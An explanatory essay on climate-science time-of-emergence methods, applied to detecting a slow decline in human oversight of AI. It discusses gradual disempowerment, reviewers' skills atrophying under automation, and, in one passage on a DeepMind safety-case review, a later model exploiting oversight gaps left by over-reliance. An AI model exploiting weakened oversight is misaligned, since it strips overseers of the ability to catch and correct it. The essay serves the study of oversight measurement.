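# Time of emergence in climate science, and how soon a decline in human oversight of AI could be measured

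## What time of emergence measures, and why ask it of dependence on AI

Time of emergence is a term from climate science for the year in which a lasting change grows large enough to stand out from a place's ordinary variations. The same warming would stand out much sooner in Jakarta than in central Siberia, because October-to-March temperatures typically stray from their trend by about 0.2 degrees in Jakarta and 2 degrees in central Siberia. *Quantifying the Lead Time Required for a Linear Trend to Emerge* (Li, Thompson and colleagues, 2017) took both figures from a set of climate simulations.

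The same question can be asked about human oversight of AI, meaning the checking, approving, correcting and stopping of what AI systems do. As AI takes on more work, people may slowly do less of this oversight, and they may also get worse at it. Such a decline would have to stand out from the ordinary variation caused by staff turnover, changes in workload and some months bringing harder cases than others. The question is how many years of records it would take to detect the decline, and whether that would leave time to act.

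### Signal, noise and baseline

The signal, also called the forced trend, is the lasting change that an outside driver produces, such as warming from greenhouse gases. The noise is the variation the same quantity would show without that driver, such as the warm and cool years that come with El Niño. Climate scientists usually express the noise as a standard deviation, a measure of how far individual years typically fall from the average.

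The baseline is the period from which climate scientists measure change. In *Framing, Context and Methods*, a chapter of the 2021 assessment by the UN's climate panel (IPCC), Chen, Rojas and colleagues use 1850–1900 for most statements about warming so far and 1995–2014 for projections. A later baseline leaves out the warming that came before it, so the signal looks smaller.

Dividing the signal by the noise gives the signal-to-noise ratio. One degree of warming gives a ratio of 5 near Jakarta and 0.5 in central Siberia. Time of emergence is the first year in which this ratio passes a chosen value, often 1 or 2, and stays above it. Li and colleagues describe staying above the value as the usual condition, though Hawkins and Sutton (2012), in *Time of emergence of climate signals*, required only that the ratio pass it once. Chen and colleagues want anyone who reports an emergence to state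 the ratio too, since "emerged" alone could mean that the ratio has passed 1 or that it has passed 2, which happens later.

Oxford's temperature record goes back to 1814, which makes the city a good example of a signal-to-noise ratio. *Observed emergence of the climate change signal*, by Hawkins, Frame and colleagues, puts Oxford's warming since the late nineteenth century at 1.72 degrees and the noise at 0.54 degrees, a ratio of 3.2. The paper labels a climate "unusual" above a ratio of 2, "unknown" above 3 and "inconceivable" above 5, compared with the baseline period. More than half of the world's land has passed a ratio of 3.

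Those labels concern harm as well as statistics. People, crops and buildings have adapted to the range of conditions they are used to, and Hawkins and Sutton expect major impacts mainly when conditions leave that range. They give the example of crop yields, for which uncertainty about future temperature often matters more than uncertainty about rainfall, because temperatures are moving much further outside the range the plants have adapted to. Comparing change with the usual range also explains why warming stands out most clearly in the tropics, even though the Arctic has warmed most.

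Institutions also settle into a usual range. A hospital or a software team hires and trains for the bad months it has known. The parallel with climate is imperfect, though, because large swings in a record of human oversight may come only from small samples or changing definitions. Siberia's large temperature swings are real, and whatever lives there has had to cope with them. A team gains no resilience from bad measurement, so a noisy record could hide a decline that was already doing damage.

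### Beginning, detection and cause

In 1938 the engineer Guy Callendar reported that temperatures were rising and suggested that carbon dioxide was partly the cause. He was right, but nobody could yet rule out a natural fluctuation. Hawkins and colleagues recount that researchers in 1980 and 1981 still could not robustly detect the carbon dioxide signal. Chen and colleagues date unequivocal detection at the global scale to the IPCC's 2001 assessment.

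The date a change begins, the date it becomes detectable, and the date someone establishes its cause can be decades apart. Someone may make a good guess at the cause long before anyone can prove that anything has changed.

Chen and colleagues define detection as showing that the climate has changed in some statistical sense, without explaining why. For example, the standard might be that natural variability alone would produce such a change less than 10 percent of the time. Detection is similar to emergence but can come at a different date, because a test can pool many years or places and pick up a trend while any single year still looks ordinary. A trend's detection time is the number of years of data needed for it to pass such a test.

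Attribution means establishing the cause of a change by weighing how much each of several factors contributed. Hawkins and Sutton treat detection as a necessary step towards attribution, but a date of emergence does not by itself identify the cause. When a reader of Ed Hawkins's Climate Lab Book blog post *The signal, the noise & the time of emergence* asked how the post's analysis differed from an attribution study, Hawkins replied that fitting a smooth trend to the temperatures does not show what caused it.

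AI researchers have already measured a change without establishing its cause. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that signs of potential disempowerment became more common over time in conversations where users had given feedback. The rise may have occurred because people began using AI differently or because different people began sending feedback.

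### The argument for a slow loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the main reason to look for a slow decline. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. People also steer these systems by voting and by choosing what to buy. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, even if no AI system seizes power. A firm might replace a department because the AI is cheaper, or a ministry might let software draft its rules because the drafts come faster. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it, and those who hold out lose ground to those who don't. Control is lost through many such steps, without a single event that a newspaper could report as the loss.

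Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice their loss of influence and stop it. They answer that people are also losing influence over the tools they would use to resist. A government could try to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing people also have reason to lobby that government and to shape what voters think. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in a loss of influence that nobody can in practice reverse.

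This argument is about incentives, and little measurement supports it so far. A shorter version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, which argues for a view. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the mechanism, criticising both this scenario and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It identifies an assumption common to such accounts, that AI keeps improving without interruption while human influence gradually declines. If progress stalled, or came in bursts that alarmed people, the scenario would need to change.

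The dispute about where civilisation is heading matters less to someone who only wants to measure oversight, because they can check whether reviewers are catching errors at a lower rate without settling it. Some narrower worries also need no claim about civilisation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to do severe harm covertly. It describes a route to harm through plain over-reliance, in which the AI gets more autonomy and staff check it less closely and gradually stop understanding what it does. A later model could then exploit the gaps in oversight.

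### Dependence as lost reversibility

People can use AI heavily without depending on it. They depend on it for a task when doing the task, checking it or taking it back without AI would be impossible or unacceptably difficult or expensive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar distinction for whole societies in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They argue that delegation alone does not establish disempowerment, since people may keep real decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

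By this test, an office that sends nine tenths of its work to AI might not be dependent if its staff regularly do some of that work unaided. But an office could be dependent even if it uses AI for a single task, because the only person who knew how to do that task may have retired. "Acceptable cost" is a matter of judgement, and a hospital will set it differently from an advertising agency.

Switching an AI system off does not restore the human capabilities it displaced. *AI Debris* (2026) calls what is left "capability debris" and describes organisations short of skilled staff, unwritten know-how and confidence in their own judgement. Retraining takes time, and skill keeps fading in the meantime. In an example from Gan and Gan's *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), a team loses 10 percent of its checking skill each period, and new training takes four periods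 to take effect. By the last period before it does, three rounds of loss have left 72.9 percent of the original skill, so a team that must never fall below 1 unit of skill has to start with 1/0.729, or about 1.37 units. Retraining that starts only when a problem appears cannot help with decisions made before the training takes effect.

### Four things that can drift separately

Whether people can still stop relying on AI depends on four things that can change separately: how much they delegate, how much they check, how well they can check, and whether they could take the task over again.

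Delegation and checking are the easier pair to count. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) suggests tracking, in software operations, the share of actions, such as releases and repairs, that AI tools initiate, and how often humans override them. The override rate is hard to interpret because it falls both when the AI makes fewer mistakes and when reviewers stop looking. The same paper warns that review can become nominal, with reviewers still giving approvals on time but no longer influencing the outcome.

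The number of checks can also hold steady while the amount of work that needs checking grows. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes measures for the use of AI in AI research and development, distinguishes between the oversight the work demands, the oversight people achieve, and their capacity to provide it. A team that still reviews 500 changes a month is falling behind if its AI now produces twice as many.

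People's ability to catch errors themselves is harder to observe, because good tools hide its decline. Gan and Gan model an organisation whose reviewers work alongside an automated checker, and they vary the checker's quality. While the checker works, the organisation catches 86.8 percent of errors with the least informative checker and 99.3 percent with the best. When the checker fails, the organisation that had the best one catches only 21.5 percent, because it let routine practice lapse when practice hardly seemed worthwhile. One with a less informative checker catches 75.0 percent. These figures come from a model, not a real workplace, and the gap mostly closes within ten periods because retraining starts at once. Still, the model shows that performance with the tool can rise while the reviewers' underlying ability falls, so employing reviewers does not guarantee that they can catch errors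 without it.

The last item, taking the task back, requires the ability to do the task as well as judge the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) mentions the loss of both abilities, performing certain tasks and judging them accurately. An editor may still spot a bad translation years after losing the fluency to write a good one. An organisation can also lose a skill without any individual getting worse. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), people who work through AI agents may never develop the foundations of expertise, so the decline could come as new staff replace experienced staff.

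### Would the decline be noticed?

Few sources address this directly, and the clearest statement comes from a paper on military AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, warn that subtle losses of human control might go undetected until people have already ceded authority. They suggest using methods similar to time series forecasting or longitudinal studies, which follow the same subjects over years, to infer the loss before the worst effects arrive. They do not specify what quantity to track or how long the record would need to be.

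Another difficulty, according to Kulveit and colleagues, is that there is no external reference point for measuring lost human influence. Climate scientists can compare today's temperatures with those of 1850–1900, but nobody kept a similar record of human influence, and the people judging whether oversight is adequate are changing along with it.

Aviation shows how a known risk can go unmeasured. As Gan and Gan recount, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly manually more often, because constant use of automation does not reinforce that skill. Three years later, a government auditor found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

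No one appears to have published a time of emergence for human oversight of AI. The closest measure is probably the "time to irreversibility" modelled in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which assumes that institutions lose 8 percent of their capacity a year, with a further 9 percent rate of atrophy from disuse. These rates match the evidence behind them only loosely. One study cited for the 8 percent figure measured skill losses of 10 to 15 percent a month, and at 10 percent a month a person would keep only about 28 percent of a skill after a year. The model also estimates when a loss becomes permanent, whereas time of emergence is the year in which a measured decline would stand out from ordinary variation. That year could come before the loss is permanent, or too late to help.

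## Separating the forced trend from natural variability

A temperature reading combines the warming trend with the effect of the weather at the time. Nobody can measure the two parts separately, so every date of emergence depends on a method for splitting them. Hawkins and Sutton split them with climate models, but other researchers have made nearly every choice in that procedure differently.

### One estimate, step by step

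Hawkins and Sutton dated the emergence of changes in near-surface air temperature, averaged over October to March or April to September, in grid boxes of 5 degrees of latitude by 5 degrees of longitude. They used simulations from 15 climate models, each covering 1950 to 2099, and measured changes relative to the 1986–2005 average.

Next they needed the signal in each box. A box's simulated temperature has random warm and cool years of its own, so they relied on the model's global average, in which such swings largely cancel. They fitted a smooth curve to that average, then found the straight-line relation that best predicted the box's temperature from the curve:

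S(t) = a × G(t) + b

Here G(t) is the smoothed global temperature in year t, a is the number of degrees the box warms for each degree of global warming, and b is a constant. In a test on ten runs of a single model, the emergence dates for each of three regions had a standard deviation of less than three years, so chance had little influence on the signal. Fitting the curve to 150 simulated years helped, but more than half of those years came after the paper was published. Someone monitoring a real record doesn't have later data to stabilize the fit.

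Hawkins and Sutton estimated the noise from each model's control run, a simulation in which greenhouse gases and other outside drivers stay at pre-industrial levels. Any variation in that run must therefore be natural variability as the model simulates it. They measured the noise as the standard deviation of the half-year averages from one year to another. Observations are less suitable for this because they also contain the warming trend and, in many regions, cover too few years.

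The last step is to find the first year in which the ratio of signal to noise passes 1, and the first in which it passes 2. Suppose a box warms by 1.2 degrees for each degree of global warming and has noise of 0.6 degrees. Its ratio reaches 1 when the world has warmed by 0.5 degrees since the baseline, and reaches 2 when the world has warmed by 1 degree. The calendar year depends on how fast emissions rise, which is why Hawkins and Sutton also expressed emergence as an amount of global warming.

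In the median model on their main maps, many tropical regions pass a ratio of 1 within a decade of the paper's publication in 2012, and a ratio of 2 before 2030. Many places outside the tropics do not reach 2 until after 2060. In northern regions, the signal generally emerges earlier in the warmer half of the year, but in the central Arctic it emerges 5 to 10 years earlier in the colder half, mainly because the area warms more then. Hawkins, in *Time of emergence of a warming signal*, describes the same kind of calculation with 37 newer models for the IPCC's 2013 assessment, in which the signal again emerged first in the tropics.

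The 15 models differed widely in both signal and noise. Even without the most extreme models at each end, their signals for 2040 differed by up to 4 degrees at high latitudes, and their noise differed by a factor of three in some places. If two models project the same steady warming for a place but one has three times the noise, its signal will take three times as long to reach the threshold, say 60 years instead of 20. When Hawkins and Sutton gave every model the same median noise, the dates did not consistently move closer together, because the signals also differed.

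### Which years to compare

Hawkins and Sutton measured change from 1986–2005 because the recent past matters most to people who are adapting now. That is reasonable, but it excludes a lot of earlier warming. Chen and colleagues estimate that global temperature rose 0.69 degrees between 1850–1900 and 1986–2005. Where noise is as low as Jakarta's 0.2 degrees, even half that much local warming would give a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.7 by the baseline period.

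Hawkins and Sutton date the emergence of many tropical regions to after 2012, whereas the Climate Lab Book post on the signal and the noise dates the earliest to the 1980s. The post measures from 1900, which probably explains most of the apparent conflict.

The choice of baseline also depends on convenience. As Chen and colleagues explain, the IPCC moved its recent baseline from 1986–2005 to 1995–2014 because the historical simulations for its 2021 assessment stop in 2014, and a later end date would have meant picking one emissions scenario over the others. The IPCC uses 1850–1900 to represent pre-industrial conditions because near-global measurements begin around then, although the world may already have warmed by about 0.1 degrees since 1750. *Emergence of multivariate climate change signals* (King, Harrington and colleagues, 2024) covers both temperature and rainfall, so it uses 1901–1930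 as an early period with adequate records of both.

The averaging period can matter as much as the baseline. Before 2012, studies often defined noise as the variation between 20-year averages, which is much smaller than the variation between single years because warm and cool years cancel. Oxford's single-year noise is 0.54 degrees. If each year were independent of the others, its 20-year averages would vary by only 0.54/√20, or about 0.12 degrees. With steady warming of 0.02 degrees a year, the signal would equal the single-year noise after 27 years and the 20-year noise after 6. Neighbouring years tend to be similar, so the true gap between the two would be smaller.

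Hawkins and Sutton accepted the later dates because they considered single-year noise more relevant to adaptation. A farmer can lose a harvest to one bad season, whatever the 20-year average. Researchers still use long averages for rainfall, which is more erratic. The IPCC's 2021 estimates of future emergence compare 20-year averages from 45 models with the mean for 1850–1900.

### Whether disagreement between models is noise

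Giorgi and Bi (2009), in *The Time Of Emergence (TOE) of precipitation change Hot-spots*, defined noise as the standard deviation between models, a definition that Hawkins and Sutton reject. They estimated when the rainfall change averaged across a set of models would exceed this noise and stay above it. Of 14 regions where they expected large changes, six emerged in the early decades of this century, including the Mediterranean and East Africa. Three emerged around mid-century, and five, including the Amazon Basin and the western United States, emerged late in the century or after it.

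Hawkins and Sutton describe Giorgi and Bi's noise as a mix of natural variability and disagreement about the size of the signal. They argue that the two should be kept separate, because natural variability is a property of the climate, while the disagreement reflects the current state of modelling. If modellers fixed an error and their projections converged, Giorgi and Bi's dates would move earlier even though the rainfall had not changed. Giorgi and Bi's definition suits a planner who wants to know when the projected change becomes larger than the experts' disagreement about it. Hawkins and Sutton's separation seems better for dating an event in the climate itself.

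Even when the two are kept apart, a control run may have too much or too little natural variability. The models that Hawkins and Sutton used overestimated year-to-year variation by up to 20 percent across the northern mid and high latitudes, compared with observations. Under steady warming, a 20 percent overestimate would give an estimated emergence time of 48 years for a signal that actually emerges after 40.

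Models may have the opposite problem with slower swings. *Lacking oceanic-driven internal multidecadal climate variability is compensated by forced variability* (2025) finds that ocean-driven variations may be too weak in many models, so their projections may understate natural variability in regions strongly influenced by the ocean. A swing lasting several decades barely changes the difference between one year and the next, but it can easily be mistaken for a trend. A control run could therefore have realistic year-to-year noise and still make a long trend look more unusual than it is.

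### Running one model many times

A single simulation, like a single record, mixes the forced trend with one sequence of warm and cool years. To separate them, modellers run the same model many times with the same greenhouse gases but slightly different starting conditions, so that each run develops its own natural swings. The average of this large ensemble of runs isolates the forced trend, or signal, and the spread of the runs around that average gives the natural variability, or noise.

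Chen and colleagues illustrate this with 100 runs of one German model. From 2011 to 2021, global surface temperature rose in some runs and fell in others, although all had the same long-term warming. Summer temperatures in the UK and the extent of Arctic sea ice also increased in some runs and decreased in others, and natural swings in these regional series sometimes hid or exaggerated the trend for more than 20 years. The heat stored in the ocean rose very similarly in every run.

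Averaging 100 independent runs cuts the random part to a tenth. Central Siberia's noise of 2 degrees, which could hide decades of warming in any one run, would shrink to 0.2 degrees in the average. Fewer runs can be enough for some purposes, such as training an emulator, a statistical approximation of a climate model that needs less computation. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (Bouabid, Souza and Ferrari, 2025) used three models with more than 40 runs each to train one.

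More runs cannot correct an error in the model, because every run repeats it. They also cannot remove chance variation from the one history that people live through. In an example from Chen and colleagues, two runs of the same model under the same emissions differ by 1 degree in regional temperature for 2081–2100, entirely because of natural variability.

### Working from observations alone

Researchers can also estimate both parts from a single observed record. The Climate Lab Book post fits a smooth curve to each place's temperatures since 1900. The rise in the curve is the signal, and the noise is the standard deviation of the residuals, the gaps between each year's temperature and the curve.

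The curve can bend to follow natural swings, which counts some of the noise as signal, so the ratios are probably slightly too high, according to the post. One reader pointed out that a more flexible curve would fit better, leaving smaller residuals and giving an earlier emergence date. Hawkins agreed that any choice of curve is somewhat arbitrary. A less flexible curve moved the dates earlier in some regions and later in others.

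A curve that is too stiff causes the reverse error. If warming speeds up and the researcher fits a straight line, the acceleration ends up in the residuals and inflates the noise estimate. Hawkins and Sutton suspected that their observational estimates of variability were slightly too large for this reason.

Hawkins and colleagues later used a less flexible curve, taking its shape from global temperature, much as Hawkins and Sutton had done within their models. Oxford warmed by about 1.45 degrees for each degree of global warming, and the smoothed global temperature had risen by 1.19 degrees by 2018. Multiplying the two gives Oxford's signal of about 1.7 degrees. The noise is the variation left after subtracting the scaled global curve from the local record. They required at least 100 years of local data, and in their test on a large ensemble, chance typically shifted the signal-to-noise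 ratio by less than 0.4 over land.

However, Oxford's growth as a city probably caused 0.1 to 0.2 degrees of that warming. Subtracting 0.2 degrees would lower the ratio from 3.2 to 2.8 and move the city's climate down from "unknown" to "unusual" on the scale that Hawkins and colleagues use.

Using the global curve also assumes that local change stays proportional to global change. Hawkins and Sutton found that this assumption had worked well for the past but could fail if greenhouse gases and aerosols stopped changing together. Aerosols are fine particles, many of them from burning fuel, and their effects can be very local. Bouabid and colleagues add that a region may not return to its earlier state if global temperature rises and then falls, and that carbon dioxide affects rainfall directly as well as through warming.

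Researchers can also subtract natural influences whose size they can estimate. According to the American Geophysical Union news item *In a first, researchers confirm global warming has accelerated in last decade*, Foster and Rahmstorf removed the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun from five global temperature records. With less noise in the records, they found that the rate of warming had nearly doubled, to as much as 0.35 degrees per decade from about 2015.

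Researchers are still developing new methods for splitting a single record. *Disentangling Forced and Internal Climate Variability in Single Realizations* (2026) uses artificial records whose true signal is known. In the standard case, the forced response accounts for a quarter of the total variance (the square of the standard deviation), and slow swings, regular oscillations and other natural variability account for nearly all the rest. The true signal in a real record is unknown, so tests on artificial records are among the few ways to check a method.

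### Where warming has emerged

The IPCC's 2021 assessment maps the period in which each region's annual temperature passed a signal-to-noise ratio of 2. It includes a separate map for each of two observational datasets to show how much the result depends on the data. One of the maps leaves a region grey if measurements cover less than half its area. Chen and colleagues conclude with high confidence that warming relative to 1850–1900 has emerged over virtually all land regions, and that it emerged earlier in the tropics than at higher latitudes. Another IPCC map shows the ratio at 1 degree of global warming, and its pattern agrees with the models.

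The 2020 results of Hawkins and colleagues are less uniform for single months. About 40 percent of land has passed a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 in its warmest month but only 20 percent in its coldest, because temperatures vary more in cold months. Rainfall has changed much less than temperature relative to its noise. About 6 percent of the world's people live where annual rainfall has increased by more than its noise, and about 2 percent live where it has decreased by that much.

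Shaw and Lenssen (2025), in *Early and widespread emergence of regional warming*, compared the observed warming trend in each region with the trends in control runs over the same number of years. They counted warming as emerged once the observed trend rose above the range containing 95 percent of the control-run trends and stayed above it. They used only the four models that best reproduced observed variability, with control runs of 500 to 2,000 simulated years. By this test, warming had emerged over more than half of the world's land by 2000 and more than 90 percent by 2020, even after allowing for measurement errors and differences between the models. On a finer grid, where the noise is larger, the current figure is 74 percent.

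Human-caused warming has not clearly emerged in parts of the Southern Ocean and the subpolar North Atlantic, according to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *New Study Provides Empirical Evidence of Human Influence on Regional Climate Change* (2026). The underlying study relates regional temperatures observed between 1850 and 2022 to the global average, and its lead author reports that models often underestimate how long emergence takes. Forster (2026) estimates that global warming in 2016–2025 was 1.26 degrees above 1850–1900, of which human activity caused 1.24.

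### When the driver changes the noise

All these ratios treat the noise as a fixed number, but the size of natural variability may change as the climate warms. Bouabid and colleagues point out that emergence studies have commonly assumed it stays about the same. Chen and colleagues consider it plausible that outside influences alter the size or timing of natural swings. For example, volcanic eruptions may affect El Niño, and aerosols may affect slow variations in the Pacific.

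Suppose a place has warmed by 2 degrees and the noise in its control run is 1 degree, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 2. If warming has also doubled the year-to-year variation, dividing by the present noise gives a ratio of only 1. The control-run noise is the better divisor for judging whether the average has left the range that people and crops had adapted to. The present noise matters more for estimating the trend from recent years, because those years vary more. Methods that use only observations tend to mix the two, because they pool residuals from quiet and volatile decades into one standard deviation.

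A driver could also widen the swings without moving the average. The signal would then be zero and there would be no year of emergence, even though damaging extremes had become more common. In the simulations that Bouabid and colleagues examined, warming changed how lopsided the distributions of South American wind speed and South Asian humidity were, and a single standard deviation cannot express that. King and colleagues list an alternative, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of values in two periods and can detect a change in spread or shape.

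AI could change the noise in human oversight too. If reviewers relied on the same AI recommendations, their decisions might become more alike, and month-to-month variation could shrink while their own skill declined. A manager might well take the reduced variation as a sign of better work.

### What oversight of AI lacks

To use this procedure in another field, researchers need a defined quantity, a record or model of how it behaves without the driver, and an estimate of the change the driver produces.

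Of the requirements for detecting a trend, AI oversight comes closest to meeting the need for a defined quantity. A hospital could already choose one, such as the share of deliberately planted errors that its reviewers catch each month, though there is no standard measure. The override rate is easy to collect, but it also depends on how good the AI is, so it could fall because the AI improved rather than because oversight weakened.

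The lack of data on the undisturbed state is a larger gap. Few organisations appear to have recorded how well their staff caught errors before AI arrived, and no one has a workplace model that could simulate a thousand years without AI. A company could keep some teams working without AI for comparison, although their members might still use it at home or learn from colleagues who use it. If a record starts now, any decline that has already happened becomes part of the baseline, as earlier warming does when warming is measured from 1986–2005.

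Models such as Gan and Gan's describe the forced trend, but they assume a rate at which skill fades. The regression also needs a variable to take the place of global temperature, and none has been established yet. A general index of AI use might work, but no one appears to have shown that oversight in individual teams changes in proportion to such an index. A hundred similar teams adopting AI could serve as a rough ensemble, because averaging across them would cancel much of the noise from staff turnover and from hard months that affect one team at a time. Averaging would not remove the effect of a new AI model that reached all the teams in the same week, and the resulting jump could easily be mistaken for part of the trend.

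## Setting the threshold and calculating the year

Researchers can use the estimated trend and noise to calculate either a time of emergence, using a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, or a detection time, using a significance test. Papers often use "emergence" for both, although the two results can be decades apart for the same place.

### Waiting for a fixed ratio

Let b be the trend in degrees per year and σ the noise in degrees. A steady trend produces a change of b × n after n years, so the signal-to-noise ratio is bn/σ. It reaches a chosen value k after

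n = kσ/b years

σ/b is the time the trend takes to produce a change as large as the noise. With noise of 0.6 degrees and a trend of 0.02 degrees a year, σ/b is 30 years, so the signal-to-noise ratio reaches 1 after 30 years and 2 after 60.

Li and colleagues put the usual range of k at 1 to 3. If the noise follows a bell curve, about one baseline year in six is more than one standard deviation above average, and about one in 44 is more than two. At k = 2, an average year is therefore as warm as a year that used to come about twice a century. How large a change must be to matter depends on what people and crops can stand, which can't be determined statistically. In 2025, Bouabid and colleagues dated emergence by a signal-to-noise ratio but called their definition somewhat arbitrary.

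The fixed-ratio rule also treats the trend as known. That was nearly true for Hawkins and Sutton, because they took their trends from climate models. Someone with a single observed record has to estimate the trend from its noisy values, and chance may make the estimate too steep or too shallow. Li and colleagues object that a ratio of 2 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular level of statistical significance.

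### Testing the trend

Their alternative starts from a straight line fitted to the record. The slope of that line will miss the true trend by some amount, and the typical size of the miss is the slope's standard error. Its square equals σ² divided by the sum of the squared distances of each year from the middle of the record. For n consecutive years that sum is n(n² − 1)/12, which is very nearly n³/12. If the yearly values are independent of one another, the standard error is therefore

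σ√12 / n^1.5

The error shrinks quickly because each extra year adds another value to average over and lengthens the span the line has to fit.

By convention, a trend is significant at the 95 percent level when the slope is about twice its standard error. Setting b equal to 2σ√12/n^1.5 and solving for n gives

n ≈ 3.6 (σ/b)^(2/3) years

When σ/b is 30, this comes to about 35 years, compared with 60 for a signal-to-noise ratio of 2. By then the temperature has risen by only 1.2 times the noise, but the line is fitted to all 35 years of data.

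In general, a trend becomes significant when the total change over n years reaches 6.9/√n standard deviations, which is 2 after 12 years and 1 after 48. If emergence takes longer than 12 years, the trend test gives an earlier date than a ratio of 2. But a signal that reaches a ratio of 1 within 48 years does so before a single record would normally show a significant trend. Scientists can date such an emergence with a climate model, but an observer with only that record could not yet confirm it.

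Li and colleagues checked their method against 30 runs of one climate model, using winter and summer land temperatures from 1970 to 2015. For each grid box, they found the first year from which at least 29 of the 30 runs continuously showed a warming trend. The map of those years closely resembled the map from the formula.

Their London figures don't quite follow from the printed inputs, a trend of 0.02 degrees a year and noise of 0.6 degrees. They report 41 years for the trend test, where those inputs give about 35, and 74 years for a ratio of 2, where the inputs give 60. Rounding may explain both differences. For example, a trend of 0.0165 and noise of 0.61 round to the printed inputs but make σ/b 37, which gives 74 years for a ratio of 2 and about 41 years for the trend test.

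The method assumes that the trend is a straight line and that the noise follows a bell curve of constant width. Li and colleagues consider a straight line reasonable for surface warming over periods of up to about 50 years. Like Hawkins and Sutton, they estimated the trend and noise from the whole period, so they had the benefit of later data.

### The chance of missing a real trend

If a trend is "just significant" after 35 years, meaning its true slope is exactly twice the standard error, the estimated slope will fall below that threshold about half the time. The test's power, which is its probability of detecting a real trend, is therefore only about 50 percent at that point.

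A planner will usually want better odds of detecting the trend. For 90 percent power, the true slope has to be about 3.3 standard errors instead of 2, which raises the constant from 3.6 to about 5.1 and the time needed from 35 years to 49. Finding no significant trend after 35 years is therefore only weak evidence that there isn't one.

Gerrodette (1987), in *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends*, used the same arithmetic in ecology to work out how many surveys it takes to tell whether an animal population is growing or shrinking. His approximation for 95 percent power amounts to a constant of 5.4, which gives 52 years in the running example. Raising the power from 50 to 90 percent adds 14 years, and raising it from 90 to 95 percent adds only three more.

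Gerrodette applied his method to sea otters off California, where a single count from an aircraft had a standard deviation of 13 percent. With one flight a year for five years, the chance of detecting growth of 10 percent a year was 72 percent. A second flight each year raised that chance to 95 percent. But if the population grew by only 30 percent in total over the five surveys, one flight a year would detect the growth about 40 percent of the time.

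Surveying less often saves money, but more change happens before it is detected. For otters increasing by 5 percent a year, with two flights per survey, counting every third year halved the number of surveys but delayed detection from 7 years to 9. By then the population would have grown by 55 percent instead of 41.

Gerrodette points out that a population falling by the same number of animals each year may reach zero before anyone detects the trend. If a population loses 10 percent of its original size every year and the noise stays at 30 percent of that size, detecting the decline with 95 percent power takes 12 annual counts, but the population reaches zero by the 11th.

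### Monthly records and autocorrelation

Many records consist of monthly values, and one month often resembles the month before. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give a formula for such records, with 90 percent power:

n = [3.3 (σ/b) √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3) years

Here σ is the standard deviation of the monthly values with the seasonal cycle removed, and b is still the trend per year. The autocorrelation φ is the correlation between one month's noise and the next month's. It is 0 if the months are independent and close to 1 if each month's noise is nearly the same as the previous month's.

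Positive autocorrelation delays detection because a run of high months followed by a run of low ones can look like a trend. It also reduces the amount of information in the record. Li and colleagues use an approximation in which n values with autocorrelation φ hold as much information as n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent values. At φ = 0.5, thirty values are equivalent to ten independent ones.

For a trend of 0.5 percent a year and monthly noise of 10 percent (σ/b = 20), Weatherhead and colleagues find that detection takes 16.3 years with no autocorrelation, 23.4 years at φ = 0.5 and 33.3 years at φ = 0.8. (The short formula is an approximation and gives 23.6 years for φ = 0.5.) Someone who ignored an autocorrelation of 0.5 would plan for a record about seven years too short. Li and colleagues could mostly ignore autocorrelation because one year's seasonal temperature over land is only weakly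 correlated with the next year's.

Without autocorrelation, the monthly formula reduces to 2.2 (σ/b)^(2/3), while Li and colleagues have 3.6 instead of 2.2. The monthly constant is smaller because the formula uses twelve values a year, which cancel the √12 in the standard error and leave σ/n^1.5. This outweighs the formula's higher power requirement, which alone would make the constant larger.

Monthly sampling does not by itself make detection earlier, because σ is the noise in monthly values in one formula and in annual averages in the other. Independent monthly noise of 10 percent shrinks to 10/√12, or 2.9 percent, in annual averages. Using 2.9 percent in the annual formula for 90 percent power gives 16.3 years again. Using the monthly figure there instead would overstate the wait by a factor of 2.3.

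Estimating φ also takes time. Weatherhead and colleagues calculate a detection time of 13.6 years for ozone measurements at Tateno, Japan. If φ were estimated from only two years of data, the plausible range would be 9 to 20 years. With five years of data, it would be about 11 to 17. A newly started record of human oversight would have the same uncertainty, and any breaks caused by changes in data collection would add to it.

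### How much the noise matters

Li and colleagues attribute most of the variation in detection times between places to differences in noise. To isolate that effect, the table uses London's rounded trend of 0.02 degrees a year with several levels of noise. Jakarta and central Siberia have different trends, so the results are not forecasts for either place.

| Noise | σ/b | Ratio of 2 | Trend just significant | 90 percent power |
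|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 degrees (Jakarta) | 10 years | 20 years | 17 years | 24 years |
| 0.3 degrees (half of London's) | 15 years | 30 years | 22 years | 31 years |
| 0.6 degrees (London) | 30 years | 60 years | 35 years | 49 years |
| 2 degrees (central Siberia) | 100 years | 200 years | 78 years | 109 years |

Siberia has ten times Jakarta's noise, so its signal takes ten times as long to emerge under the fixed-ratio rule. Under the trend test it takes only 4.6 times as long, because the emergence time depends on the noise to the power of two thirds. The Siberian figures are also well beyond the 50 years over which it is safe to assume a straight-line trend.

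Halving the noise halves the wait to reach a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, from 60 years to 30 for London. It shortens the wait for the trend test by 37 percent, from 35 years to 22. Doubling the trend has the same effect.

### Why the crossing must last

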